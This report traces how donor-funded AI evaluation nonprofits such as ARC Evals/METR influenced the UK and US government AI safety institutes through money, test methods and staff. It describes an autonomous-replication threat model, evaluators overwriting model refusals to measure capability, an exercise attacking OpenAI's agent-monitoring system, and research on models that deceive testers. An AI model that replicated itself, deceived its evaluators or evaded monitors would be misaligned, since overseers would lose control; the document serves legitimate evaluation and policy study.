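# Did philanthropy-funded AI evaluation groups lay the ground for the UK and US government AI safety institutes?

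## The evaluation groups, the government institutes and the question

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. The evaluations discussed here mostly concern abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as breaking into computer systems, helping someone build a biological weapon, or working for long stretches outside human control. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their own frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, in this way. From 2022, a few nonprofits outside these companies began to run such tests too. Much of their money came from safety philanthropy, meaning donors who fund work on catastrophic risk from AI, such as Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In November 2023, the British and American governments each founded an institute to test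 frontier models themselves. The question is how much those two institutes owe to the earlier groups.

### How an evaluation works

Beth Barnes founded METR, the best known of the nonprofits, and described its method in an interview with Filan (2024), *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*. She starts from a threat model, a concrete story of how something very bad might happen, whereas a machine learning benchmark is usually just a data set and need not relate to any particular danger. One such story is autonomous replication, in which a model finds computing power for itself and keeps running on it. The evaluator works out what the model would have to do along the way, such as finding someone to rent it servers while a government tries to prevent this. Each activity then has to become a task that a programmer can code, run repeatedly and score.

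Each step in designing an evaluation loses some realism. Evaluators can't let a model commit real crimes to test whether it can, so they use analogous tasks. The most realistic task might take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars in computing, so they write shorter, cheaper ones and try to check that success on these is still evidence about performance on the long one. Before running the final set of tasks, they practise on a separate set to fix failures caused by a broken setup rather than by the model.

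In autonomy evaluations, a model uses tools to work on long tasks without human help. METR now often reports the results as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Governments use a wider mix of evaluations. *Our First Year*, an account of the UK institute's first twelve months by its director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, describes automated question sets that give quick results, red-teaming in which threat experts probe a model in depth, and human uplift studies. In an uplift study, which resembles a randomised trial, novices or students attempt part of a harmful task with AI help, and researchers measure how much the help improved their results.

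A good score on any of these is easier to interpret than a bad one. A success shows that the model can do the task, but a model that fails might still succeed with a different prompt or a little extra training. Barnes told Filan that evaluators had no good evidence of upper bounds on what a model could do, though she added that the public found fewer surprises in GPT-4 after her team tested it than the team had forecast. Low scores can also mislead when people take the tests. A research engineer from Anthropic scored nothing on one of METR's tasks after spending the whole time on an ambitious approach that did not work. Ilott and Leung accordingly deny that their institute's tests are safety certificates. Running an evaluation well is largely a craft, which is one reason to trace what the institutes inherited through people as well as published tests.

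### Why the developers' own tests were not enough

The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the British government team that became the UK institute, wrote in its first progress report that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, or companies would be "marking their own homework". A developer that tests its own model wants to release it, and chooses which tests to run, how hard to probe the model and what to publish.

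The Taskforce had a government team in mind. The same argument supports a third-party evaluator, meaning a body outside both the developer and the government that tests the developer's models or reviews its safety practices. But evaluators mostly want to do pre-deployment testing, which means testing a model before its public release, and for that even an outside body needs the developer's consent. After its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, METR stressed that it had not audited either model. It had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, with no right to share its findings outside the companies, and it called the exercises informal pilots or research collaborations.

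Anthropic has since said that a proper outside evaluator needs expertise, financial and operational independence, access that extends to how the company trained and safeguarded a model, and freedom to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). It said this when it gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools. They are embedded evaluators, meaning staff of a third-party evaluator who work inside a developer with access close to that of its employees. AI companies can still limit outside evaluators' access or do without them, as the Associated Press pointed out in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

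### The nonprofits

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, began inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC). According to the EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center*, ARC was founded in 2021 by Paul Christiano, who had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI. On 9 September 2022 Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, advertised two jobs on a new team that she ran at ARC, reporting to Christiano. Her advertisement, *Evaluations project ARC is hiring a researcher and a webdev* (2022), explained that the tests would let a developer make a conditional promise. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, the developer would train nothing larger until the model also reached a certain level of alignment, roughly the degree to which a model does what its makers intend. The team planned to share its evaluations with the laboratories. METR later included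 governments in its account of its work, writing that it wanted its protocols to serve any evaluator, whether a government, a company's own team or another nonprofit.

The team was called ARC Evals until it left ARC and became METR in December 2023. METR's *Featured Research* lists an assessment of GPT-4 and Claude, dated 17 March 2023, as its first.

Several other groups come into the story:

- Apollo Research, based in London, studies whether models deceive the people who use and test them. It took part with the UK institute in testing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the Greek outlet LiFO reported in *«Νομίζω ότι με δοκιμάζετε»*.
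- Redwood Research, based in Berkeley, works on ways to use AI systems safely even if the systems are working against their operators. In October 2026 METR published the results of a joint exercise in which one employee from each group spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents.
- The Center for AI Safety, under Dan Hendrycks, does safety research, provides research infrastructure and advises policymakers.
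- SecureBio is a biosecurity nonprofit. It carries out narrow reviews for Anthropic, and needs the company's approval before it publishes them.

RAND belongs on the list because it is also a nonprofit that worked with the Taskforce, but it dates from the 1940s, employs far more people than all the other groups combined, and has long relied mainly on government contracts. Safety donors fund only part of its work, so anything the institutes got from RAND is weaker evidence of safety philanthropy's influence than the same thing from ARC Evals would be.

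### The two institutes

The UK institute grew out of a taskforce in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose chair, Ian Hogarth, reported jointly to the department's Secretary of State and the Prime Minister. Hogarth wrote that when he arrived in June 2023, the department employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI. The government renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September 2023 and launched it as the AI Safety Institute at its summit that November. It has been called the AI Security Institute since 14 February 2025. It remained one organisation throughout, and this report calls it "the UK institute" at every stage.

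Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. NIST set it up as the US AI Safety Institute at President Biden's direction, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. On 3 June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". In September 2026 the president ordered agencies to stop writing "artificial intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, and the US centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

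That last change affected little more than the wording. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists almost the same duties that MeriTalk listed in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". Both lists include voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and assessments of foreign systems.

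| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 September 2022 | Barnes advertises jobs on ARC's new evaluation team |
| 17 March 2023 | ARC's team reports on its tests of GPT-4 and Claude |
| 7 September 2023 | The UK team becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce and publishes its first progress report |
| 19 September 2023 | ARC Evals announces that it will leave ARC |
| November 2023 | The UK and the US found their AI Safety Institutes |
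| 4 December 2023 | ARC Evals becomes METR |
| 16 April 2024 | The US institute names Christiano head of AI safety |
| 14 February 2025 | The UK institute becomes the AI Security Institute |
| 3 June 2025 | The US institute becomes CAISI |
| By 12 October 2026 | CAISI becomes CAISSI |
| 15 October 2026 | Anthropic announces employee-level access for six METR researchers |
| 5 November 2026 | METR publishes a study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models |

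The last two entries are easy to confuse. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the work behind the November study began well before the embedding arrangement and was separate from it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

### The claim, and what would support it

The claim that these nonprofits laid the ground has two parts. The first is that they supplied the institutes with test methods, staff, and a model for the agreements under which developers let outsiders test unreleased systems. The second is that what governments can now do either builds on that work or replaces it. Either part could be true without the other. An institute might have learned everything from ARC Evals and still leave METR with plenty to do. METR has a presence inside Anthropic, while the Associated Press reports that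 the US centre has no permanent leader and no longer publishes its research. These facts count against the idea that governments have simply replaced the nonprofits.

British officials have given two accounts of how their government's AI safety work began. The Taskforce wrote in September 2023 that leading on AI safety did not mean starting from scratch, and it named ARC Evals first among its partners. Ilott and Leung wrote a year later that there had been "no playbook" for an AI safety institute. Both accounts can be true, because a government can borrow tests without having an example to follow in setting up the organisation that runs them. But both also served an interest, since the Taskforce was eleven weeks old and stood to gain credibility from well-regarded partners, and the institute, on its first anniversary, had reason to stress how much it had built itself. Better evidence has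 to come from tracing specific transfers through four channels: money, test methods, staff and access to unreleased models. In each channel, the claim requires a documented transfer that came before the government work it is said to have shaped and made a difference to it.

A documented transfer means that something identifiable passed from a nonprofit to an institute. It might be a set of tasks that the institute ran, a named person who changed employer, or a term in a developer's agreement with a nonprofit that reappears in the developer's agreement with a government. An announcement of a partnership is only a promise of such a transfer. A grant to a nonprofit did not pay for a government institute, so it counts only if it paid for something that was then transferred in one of these ways.

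ARC tested GPT-4 more than seven months before either institute existed, but the gap is smaller for the UK, where the Taskforce was already at work by June 2023. METR first published time horizons in 2025, so they cannot have shaped the founding of either institute, though the institutes may have used them later. METR also drew on the UK institute's work, building its own platform, Hawk, on Inspect, the testing software that the institute released for anyone to use.

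The hardest thing to establish is whether a transfer made a difference, because that depends on what would have happened without it. The institutes could also have drawn on universities, the developers' own testing teams and commercial security firms. The Taskforce announced a partnership with one security firm, Trail of Bits, on the same day as its partnership with ARC Evals. A nonprofit and an institute may also resemble each other because both were reacting to the same models and the same fears. The difference a transfer made will usually be a matter of degree, such as months saved or a kind of test that would otherwise have come later or in a worse form.

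A claim can pass on transfer and timing and still fail, as an invented case shows. Suppose that in January 2023 a nonprofit publishes forty tasks that measure how well a model finds flaws in the software of water utilities. In March 2024 a government institute downloads the tasks, runs them on three unreleased models and credits the nonprofit in its report. The transfer is documented, and the nonprofit was fourteen months ahead. But in autumn 2023 the institute had hired a security firm to write tasks on the same flaws. The firm delivered them in the same week as the download, and they ranked the three models in the same order. Without the nonprofit, the institute would have tested the same ability in the same month and reported the same result to ministers. If the firm had needed another year, the download and the credit would be the same, but without the nonprofit the three models would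 have gone on sale before anyone in government had checked them for that ability.

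## Who paid: donors' grants and public budgets

ARC's evaluation team started on money that donors had given to ARC as a whole. In 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended two general support grants, which ARC could spend on any of its work. The first was $265,000 in March, and the second was $1,250,000 over two years in November. The second figure and both dates come from *Alignment Research Center* (2022), a grant record kept by Good Ventures, the foundation that funds much of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking. Both times, Open Philanthropy described ARC as a group working on alignment techniques that industry could adopt. It did not mention evaluations, although Barnes had advertised jobs on the new team two months before the second grant.

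Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gave a larger sum. The fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) lists $2,179,000 from him to ARC, again for general support. This was more than twice any other grant in that round. The three grants totaled about $3.7 million.

The evaluation team got money under its own name in the next round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists $3,247,000 for it from Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. This was the largest sum on the list, about three times what Redwood Research received. On 30 April 2023, Austin (2023) wrote in *Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 H1 recs* that the list had just been announced.

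By then ARC had already reported on its tests of GPT-4 and Claude, so the published grants that could have paid for those tests are the general ones from 2022. Open Philanthropy supplied about two-fifths of that money. The funders' records do not show how ARC divided the money between evaluations and Christiano's theoretical research.

| Date | Source of the money | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
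| March 2022 | Open Philanthropy | ARC | $265,000 |
| November 2022 | Open Philanthropy | ARC, over two years | $1,250,000 |
| Second half of 2022 | Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | ARC | $2,179,000 |
| April 2023 | Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | ARC Evals | $3,247,000 |
| August 2023 | Longtermism Fund | ARC Evals | $220,000 |

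The Future of Life Institute published a grant of $1,401,000 for ARC Evals on 6 July 2023. The $3,247,000 in the fourth row most likely includes this grant, because the institute was one of the two funders of the April round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund warned that some of the grants it listed might fall through for practical reasons, so its figures are what the funders intended to give.

### What the donors thought they were buying

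None of these funders described its grant as preparation for a government institute. The Future of Life Institute expected ARC Evals to show how far away dangerous AI was and to create metrics "that labs can make commitments around", which was close to the conditional promise in Barnes's job advertisement. Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund August 2023 Grants Report* (2023) came closer to public policy. It described a two-step approach to governing AI, first assessing whether a new system could cause a catastrophe and then, if so, requiring strong guarantees that it would not. ARC Evals would mainly do the first step. The report did not say who would impose the guarantees.

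A government could still use tests that donors had paid for with companies in mind. But the grant descriptions don't support the idea that philanthropists planned the institutes and funded a prototype.

The largest grant also rested on the judgement of very few people. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, six recommenders each specified how valuable an extra dollar would be to each applicant at different levels of funding. An algorithm then had the recommenders take turns distributing the money according to those values. They discussed the result, revised their numbers and ran it again. The funders decided how far to defer to each recommender and could adjust the final amounts. The fund designed this process to favour applicants that at least one recommender was excited about, so a large grant did not need broad agreement. Government procurement rarely works this way, and a small team with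 no track record might have struggled to win a public contract of the same size in 2022.

Even so, ARC Evals was short of money. Longview Philanthropy, which chooses the Longtermism Fund's grants, recommended the fund's $220,000 grant to ARC Evals mainly to pay for staff. Giving What We Can reported that the team still needed millions of dollars to carry out its plans for the following 18 months.

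Apollo Research's 2023 appeal for donations, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, put the annual cost of one technical employee in London at $150,000 to $250,000, including computing and overheads. At those rates, $3,247,000 would have paid for 13 to 21 people for a year, or fewer in California if salaries there were higher.

### Apollo Research and the other groups

Safety donors paid for Apollo from the beginning. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research* (2023) records $1,535,480 in start-up funding in June 2023, the month Hogarth arrived at the Taskforce. According to the amounts listed by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), Tallinn gave Apollo $882,500 through three connected channels in the second half of that year. One of them was Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme with its own recommenders. Good Ventures' *Apollo Research* (2024) records a further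 $2,178,700 in general support in May 2024.

Only the first of these grants clearly came before the two institutes, by five months. Apollo was too young in 2023 to have built much that a government could take over, and that autumn it was still looking for about $600,000 to hire three more researchers. Its early funding therefore matters more to the institutes' later work than to their founding.

In 2022 Open Philanthropy was backing a range of approaches and gave ARC one of the smaller sums, although ARC Evals looks like the obvious investment in hindsight. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* (2022) records a grant of $5,160,000 to that group in November 2022, more than four times what ARC received in the same month. Tallinn's money also went to the Center for AI Safety and to SecureBio, which got $548,000 in the second half of 2023.

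### Did safety philanthropy pay for METR?

Before November 2023, every published grant described above to ARC or its evaluation team came from safety donors. That changed after the team became independent as METR and received money from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. METR calls this its "first institutional-scale funding". According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, the initiative raised about $38 million in October 2024 for Canary, a joint effort with RAND to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of this was for METR, more than five times the grant of April 2023. The funding came eleven months after the institutes were founded.

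The backers of the Audacious Project include the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, MacKenzie Scott, the Skoll Foundation and the ELMA Philanthropies. They give to many causes, and the other recipients that year included an Argentine team of forensic anthropologists and the Great Barrier Reef Foundation. METR's current supporters are similarly mixed, and include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Safety donors also still support METR, through Longview's pooled funds and grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

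Coefficient Giving is not on METR's list of funders, which is surprising because it funded both ARC and Apollo under its old name. The list ends with "many others", so METR may still have received money from it. METR does not explain the omission there, and neither does Barnes's appeal to donors on the EA Forum, which discusses METR's independence and conflicts of interest at some length. Neither text supports the idea that METR turned down Coefficient Giving's money to protect its independence.

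Whatever the reason, it has little bearing on the founding of the institutes, because ARC had Open Philanthropy's money when its team tested GPT-4. METR has been philanthropy-funded throughout, though "funded by safety philanthropy" describes its early years much better than the present. The Audacious grant came too late to affect either institute's founding, but it could have influenced their later work, since METR said it would use some of the money to help governments run tests.

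### Money from the companies

METR reports that it has never accepted funding from an AI company, though the companies whose models it tests could easily afford to pay. It does accept free access to models and free tokens, the units of text developers use to measure and bill model use. METR calls the quantity of tokens "significant" and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. In an earlier statement about its role as an auditor, METR said that companies had provided computing credits and some kinds of non-public access.

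Free tokens have a cash value, which METR does not state. If a donor disliked a report and stopped giving, METR could look for another donor. It could not replace a developer's consent in the same way. Refusing payment from a company therefore removes one way for the company to influence its evaluator, but the company can still withhold consent.

METR's rule on gifts from individual employees has become stricter. Barnes said in her appeal that METR was open to donations from AI laboratory employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now says it cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. The last phrase matters because wealthy donors often give through funds that are legally separate from them but follow their advice.

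Under the old rule, employees of the companies METR tests could have provided almost half of its income. That would have looked bad even if none of them had asked for anything in return, especially now that six METR researchers work inside Anthropic. But many people at these companies worry about catastrophic risk and have become rich from their shares, so under the new rule METR is turning away some of its most natural supporters.

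METR also competes with the same companies for staff. It said in the appeal that hiring was the main limit on its research, and that fundraising constrained hiring because AI companies' pay was rising so fast. Donors were in effect paying to keep researchers from going to those companies. A government institute has the same hiring problem and less freedom to set salaries, so it was valuable to have people available whom donors had already paid to learn the work outside a company.

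### Public budgets

In April 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced its grant to ARC Evals, and the British government announced an initial £100 million for the team that became the UK institute, more than thirty times the size of the grant. The institute's budget later ran at about £66 million a year. In 2025 the government allocated it £240 million, a multi-year sum that would last a little over three and a half years at that rate.

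On 24 October 2026, the UK government said it would invest an additional £120 million in the institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. This was days before the annual budget and after a series of security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The article doesn't specify how many years the money covers. The same package includes £100 million for a separate body, a national AI Biosecurity Lab.

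The US centre has had a budget of about $10 million a year. METR's share of the Audacious grant alone would have funded the centre for more than a year and a half.

Britain's £100 million could have paid for any test that ARC Evals had written, many times over, but in June 2023 the department lacked experienced staff. ARC's donors had paid a team to practise during the previous year. A government that started in spring 2023 could not make up that time, but it could hire members of the team or work with them. The value of the donors' grants to Britain depends on whether it did.

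On cost alone, the US institute had a stronger reason than its UK counterpart to rely on outsiders. An organisation that must cover cyber, biological and chemical risks on $10 million a year has little to spend on inventing methods. It has more to gain from published tests and from recruits who already know how to run them. This is a reason to expect that the US institute borrowed from outsiders, but it doesn't show that it did.

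### METR's $71 million

On 14 August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. This figure is not a sound basis for comparing METR's annual income with that of the US centre or the UK institute, although it appears to be seven times the first and close to the second.

A commitment may cover several years, whereas an annual budget covers one year, after which a legislature can renew it. If METR's $71 million in commitments covered three years, it would be worth about $24 million a year, which is more than twice the US centre's budget but only about a quarter of the UK institute's £66 million. METR said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work could make excellent use of around $5 million in 2026. At $15 million a year, the $71 million would last more than four and a half years, though METR also had plans outside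 those three lines and may have expanded its plans since.

Some commitments also depend on other donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows $548,000 for METR, but $428,000 of that was a matching pledge from Tallinn, which he would pay only as other donors gave. Counting the full $548,000 as 2025 income would overstate what METR could spend if those donors did not give. The value of the $71 million depends considerably on how much of it carries such conditions.

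Comparing dollar amounts can also understate an organisation's resources. METR receives free tokens, which save it money but are not a cash commitment. A public body may likewise use computers, buildings or security services that another part of government pays for. A fairer comparison would use each organisation's annual spending and value these contributions in the same way. The available figures allow only a rough comparison. METR can now probably outspend the US centre on the subjects they share, but it remains much smaller than the UK institute.

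### Governments as funders of the nonprofits

METR now lists the UK institute among its supporters, alongside foundations and pooled funds, but does not give the amount of its support. The European AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees general-purpose AI models, pays METR for technical assistance under a contract. METR says the contract provides a small part of its income and supports the Office's approach to assessing loss-of-control risks, the danger that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

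These payments came too late to have influenced how the UK institute began, but they suggest that governments have not fully replaced the nonprofits. A government that could do all of METR's work itself would have little reason to pay METR. The European contract is the clearer example, because the Office is buying help with a specific task. A contribution from the UK institute might instead be meant to keep an independent evaluator in business, but this is hard to tell without knowing the amount or the terms.

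Public funding creates its own conflict of interest. It poses little danger to METR's judgements about companies, because METR's rules protect those judgements and neither the UK government nor the EU sells frontier models. The danger would be greater if METR had to assess how well the UK institute tests models, or comment on a European rule it had helped design.

Donors still support organisations that governments also pay. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended that Tallinn give $1,022,000 to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, almost twice what it recommended for METR. The UK institute's Alignment Project goes further by combining public, private and donor money in one research fund. A researcher with a grant from that fund is supported by both philanthropic and government money, unlike anyone at ARC Evals when it tested GPT-4.

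## Test methods: what the nonprofits devised and what the institutes adopted

The donors' general grants of 2022 paid for a small team to design an autonomy evaluation and try it on GPT-4 and Claude. This pilot had most of the parts of the institutes' later tests of AI agents. Some of those parts were already common knowledge among researchers, so a resemblance between two tests is weak evidence of influence. Particular tasks, measurements and software that one organisation took from another are better evidence.

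### ARC Evals' first autonomy evaluation

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, modelled a threat they called autonomous replication and adaptation. An AI system has this ability to the extent that it can earn money, use it to buy computing power, install and improve itself on new machines, and abandon failing strategies, without human help. A system that could do all this might run for years in thousands or millions of copies. Putting a limit on the harm it could do would be very hard, because even crude crimes such as blackmail become serious at that scale.

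The team's definition did not require a model to be able to escape by stealing its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because a person might leak or steal them. A threshold that assumed the developer still had sole control of the weights would not cover that case.

Nobody could safely test the whole threat, so the team wrote twelve tasks that each covered a part of it. The easiest involved finding a password in a file system or looking up a fact on Wikipedia. Harder ones involved setting up a digital currency wallet or finding out who had recently joined a company. The hardest were retraining a small language model on rented servers and running a simulated phishing attack on a consenting student.

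The team thought that all twelve tasks were easier than surviving unaided in the real world. A model that could replicate and adapt should therefore be able to do most or all of them, and a model that failed most of them was probably far from having that ability. But a model could pass all twelve and still be unable to replicate. The team also varied the obstacles so that one weakness would not decide many of the results. For example, agents often failed to open accounts with online services, so the team supplied the accounts for most tasks.

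Each task came with four sets of instructions. One was for the model, and the other three were for people, covering how to prepare the machine, which parts of the outside world to simulate, and what would count as completing the task.

A language model only produces text, so the team wrote a scaffolding program to turn text into actions. The program sends the model a goal and a list of commands. The model writes its reasoning and then its next command. The program runs the command on a virtual machine, adds the output to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model returns an answer or gets hopelessly stuck. The team built four agents, two with the released GPT-4, one with an early version of GPT-4 and one with Claude. The simplest could only run commands and record its reasoning. The others could also browse the web in text form and hand parts of a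 job to a fresh copy of the model.

Human overseers mostly watched, but they checked any action that would affect the outside world and sometimes simulated its result. For example, a phishing email went to an overseer, who played the student it targeted. Overseers also corrected faults in the team's tools. When a model refused an unethical request, they replaced the refusal with a sentence such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task" and let the model continue. In one phishing run they did this ten times, for about 6% of the agent's actions. They replaced refusals because the team wanted to know what the models could do rather than what they were willing to do, and because someone who had stolen a model might train it to stop refusing.

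A person marked each run as complete, partially complete or not complete. Of the 48 runs, nine were complete and three were partially complete. All four agents found the password. The best agent completed four of the twelve tasks, and no agent completed any of the other eight.

Many of the failures looked more like confusion than a lack of knowledge. Agents repeated failed commands, or invented an answer when they could not find one. In the longest phishing run, the agent researched a different person with the same name as the student. Another agent had to make sure the program controlling it would always restart after a crash. It wrote a command that would have shut the program down if it had really been on that machine.

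Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from being able to replicate and adapt. They did not think their tests could rule out this ability in the next generation of models unless someone also tested those models during training. Better scaffolding or further training could make the same model more capable. The released GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than the early version, although OpenAI's additional training had aimed to make it helpful and harmless, not better at tasks like these.

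ARC Evals did not claim its agent design as a major technical contribution, because other researchers had published similar designs. The institutes' agents used much the same design, which the institutes credited to ReAct, one of those already published. The institutes also practised on a separate set of tasks before the real test, as METR does, but machine learning researchers had done this for decades. Neither similarity shows that the institutes borrowed from ARC Evals. The tasks are better evidence, because an institute that runs METR's task must have got it from METR, directly or indirectly.

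### The time horizon

A count of completed tasks stops being informative once a model completes nearly all of them. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used the time horizon to put METR's results on a scale that depends less directly on the number of tasks. They credited Richard Ngo with proposing the measure, and Joe Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra with similar earlier concepts. Carlsmith and Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, so people at one of ARC's funders had also contributed to the idea.

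The first suite had 170 tasks, which would each take a skilled person between one second and 30 hours. One three-second task was to pick a particular kind of file from four file names. An eight-hour task was to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster. METR paid people with an average of about five years' relevant experience to do most of the tasks, and recorded more than 800 attempts lasting 2,529 hours in total. It measured a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which limits the effect of one very slow person. Each AI agent then attempted each task about eight times.

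METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates h and β separately for each model. When a task is as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and the formula gives 50%. With base-2 logarithms, β is the effect of doubling the task's length.

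METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 on this suite were 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. These two numbers are enough to work out the slope:

- The difference between log₂ 289 and log₂ 27 is 3.42, so the two tasks are 3.42 doublings apart.
- σ(x) equals 0.8 when x is about 1.386.
- The slope is therefore 1.386 / 3.42, or about 0.41 per doubling.

A one-hour task is 2.27 doublings shorter than 289 minutes. Multiplying 2.27 by 0.41 gives about 0.92, and σ(0.92) is about 0.71, so the curve predicts that the model would succeed on 71% of one-hour tasks. It predicts about 43% for eight-hour tasks. Each halving of a task's length multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5. The odds are even at 289 minutes, about 2.5 to 1 at one hour and 4 to 1 at 27 minutes.

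For the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, it was almost eleven times shorter. It could do half of the tasks that take a person most of a working day, but it failed about one in five tasks that take less than half an hour. The 80% figure is therefore more useful to anyone who needs reliable work.

The percentages are also averages over tasks that differ a lot. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

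The human times also call for caution because METR's testers lacked the background an employee would have. In one check, Kwa and colleagues gave contractors problems from METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. A two-hour task on METR's scale might therefore take an experienced employee much less time. The agents also did worse on "messy" tasks, such as those without clear feedback, although their results on these improved at a similar rate to their results on other tasks.

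A horizon for software also does not carry over to other work. METR (2026) found that horizons were fairly similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where a model had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger suite of 228 tasks, including 31 of eight hours or more, up from 14. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 11%. On 3 March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. METR (2026) then examined how uncertainty in the human times might distort the results. Correcting for this could lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

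The larger suite soon became too easy as well. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its published measurements and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate a horizon, METR needs many tasks near the length at which a model starts to fail. It has few tasks that long, so a handful of results can change the estimate a great deal. At the start of September, the May entry was still the latest in the log of updates, which had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

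### What the institutes ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested two models before their release. They published the tasks they used and named most of their authors, so readers can check what the institutes took from the nonprofits. One of the models was an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made by Anthropic (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Each institute ran its own tests on it, and both looked at cyber abilities, software and AI development, and safeguards, which are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. The US institute also published results for biology.

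| Institute | Subject | Tasks | Who wrote them |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Software, machine learning and reasoning | 8 task families | METR |
| UK | Reasoning | 3 levels of GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants | Researchers including Yann LeCun |
| UK | Software | Bugged Tools | OpenAI |
| UK | Software | 2 families of faulty computers to repair | Sad Servers, a public website |
| UK | Cyber | 32 private challenges | The institute's own staff and outside security experts |
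| UK | Cyber | 15 public challenges | The CSAW security competition |
| UK | Safeguards | Criminal Activity, a private set of 115 requests | The institute, in consultation with the Home Office |
| UK | Safeguards | AgentHarm | The institute and Gray Swan AI, a security company |
| UK | Effect of attacks on ability | GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions | Academic and industry researchers |
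| UK and US | Safeguards | HarmBench | Researchers including Dan Hendrycks |
| US | Cyber | Cybench, with 40 challenges | Stanford researchers, using challenges from four competitions |
| US | Machine learning | 9 tasks from MLAgentBench | Stanford researchers |
| US | Biology | 1,166 questions from LAB-Bench | FutureHouse, a nonprofit that develops AI for biology |

METR wrote eight of the UK institute's fourteen task families for software, machine learning and reasoning. A family is a group of variations on one job, such as fixing the bugs in a small software library. Six of the eight came from METR's private suite, so METR must have given the institute access to them.

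METR also supplied the longest tasks in the UK institute's published suite, including all three families with tasks that take a person an hour or more. Both machine learning families came from METR too. Of all the tasks in the suite, METR's came closest to testing sustained work without human help, though the institute could have found or written others.

METR supplied 30 of the 384 individual variations, but its share of the headline scores was much larger because the institute averaged its results by family. A METR family with two variations counted as much as OpenAI's Bugged Tools, which had 197.

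The UK institute also took most of its estimates of how long the tasks take people from METR, and added some informal estimates of its own. It used them to divide the suite into tasks shorter and longer than an hour. METR didn't publish its method for calculating time horizons until the following spring, so the institute could not have copied the idea of sorting tasks by human time from that paper.

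METR often uses the term "task family" and has standardised the format in which it writes tasks. The institute's use of the same term suggests that it borrowed some of the suite's organisation as well as the tasks. This is much weaker evidence than the credits to METR, since the institute could have used the term without adopting the format.

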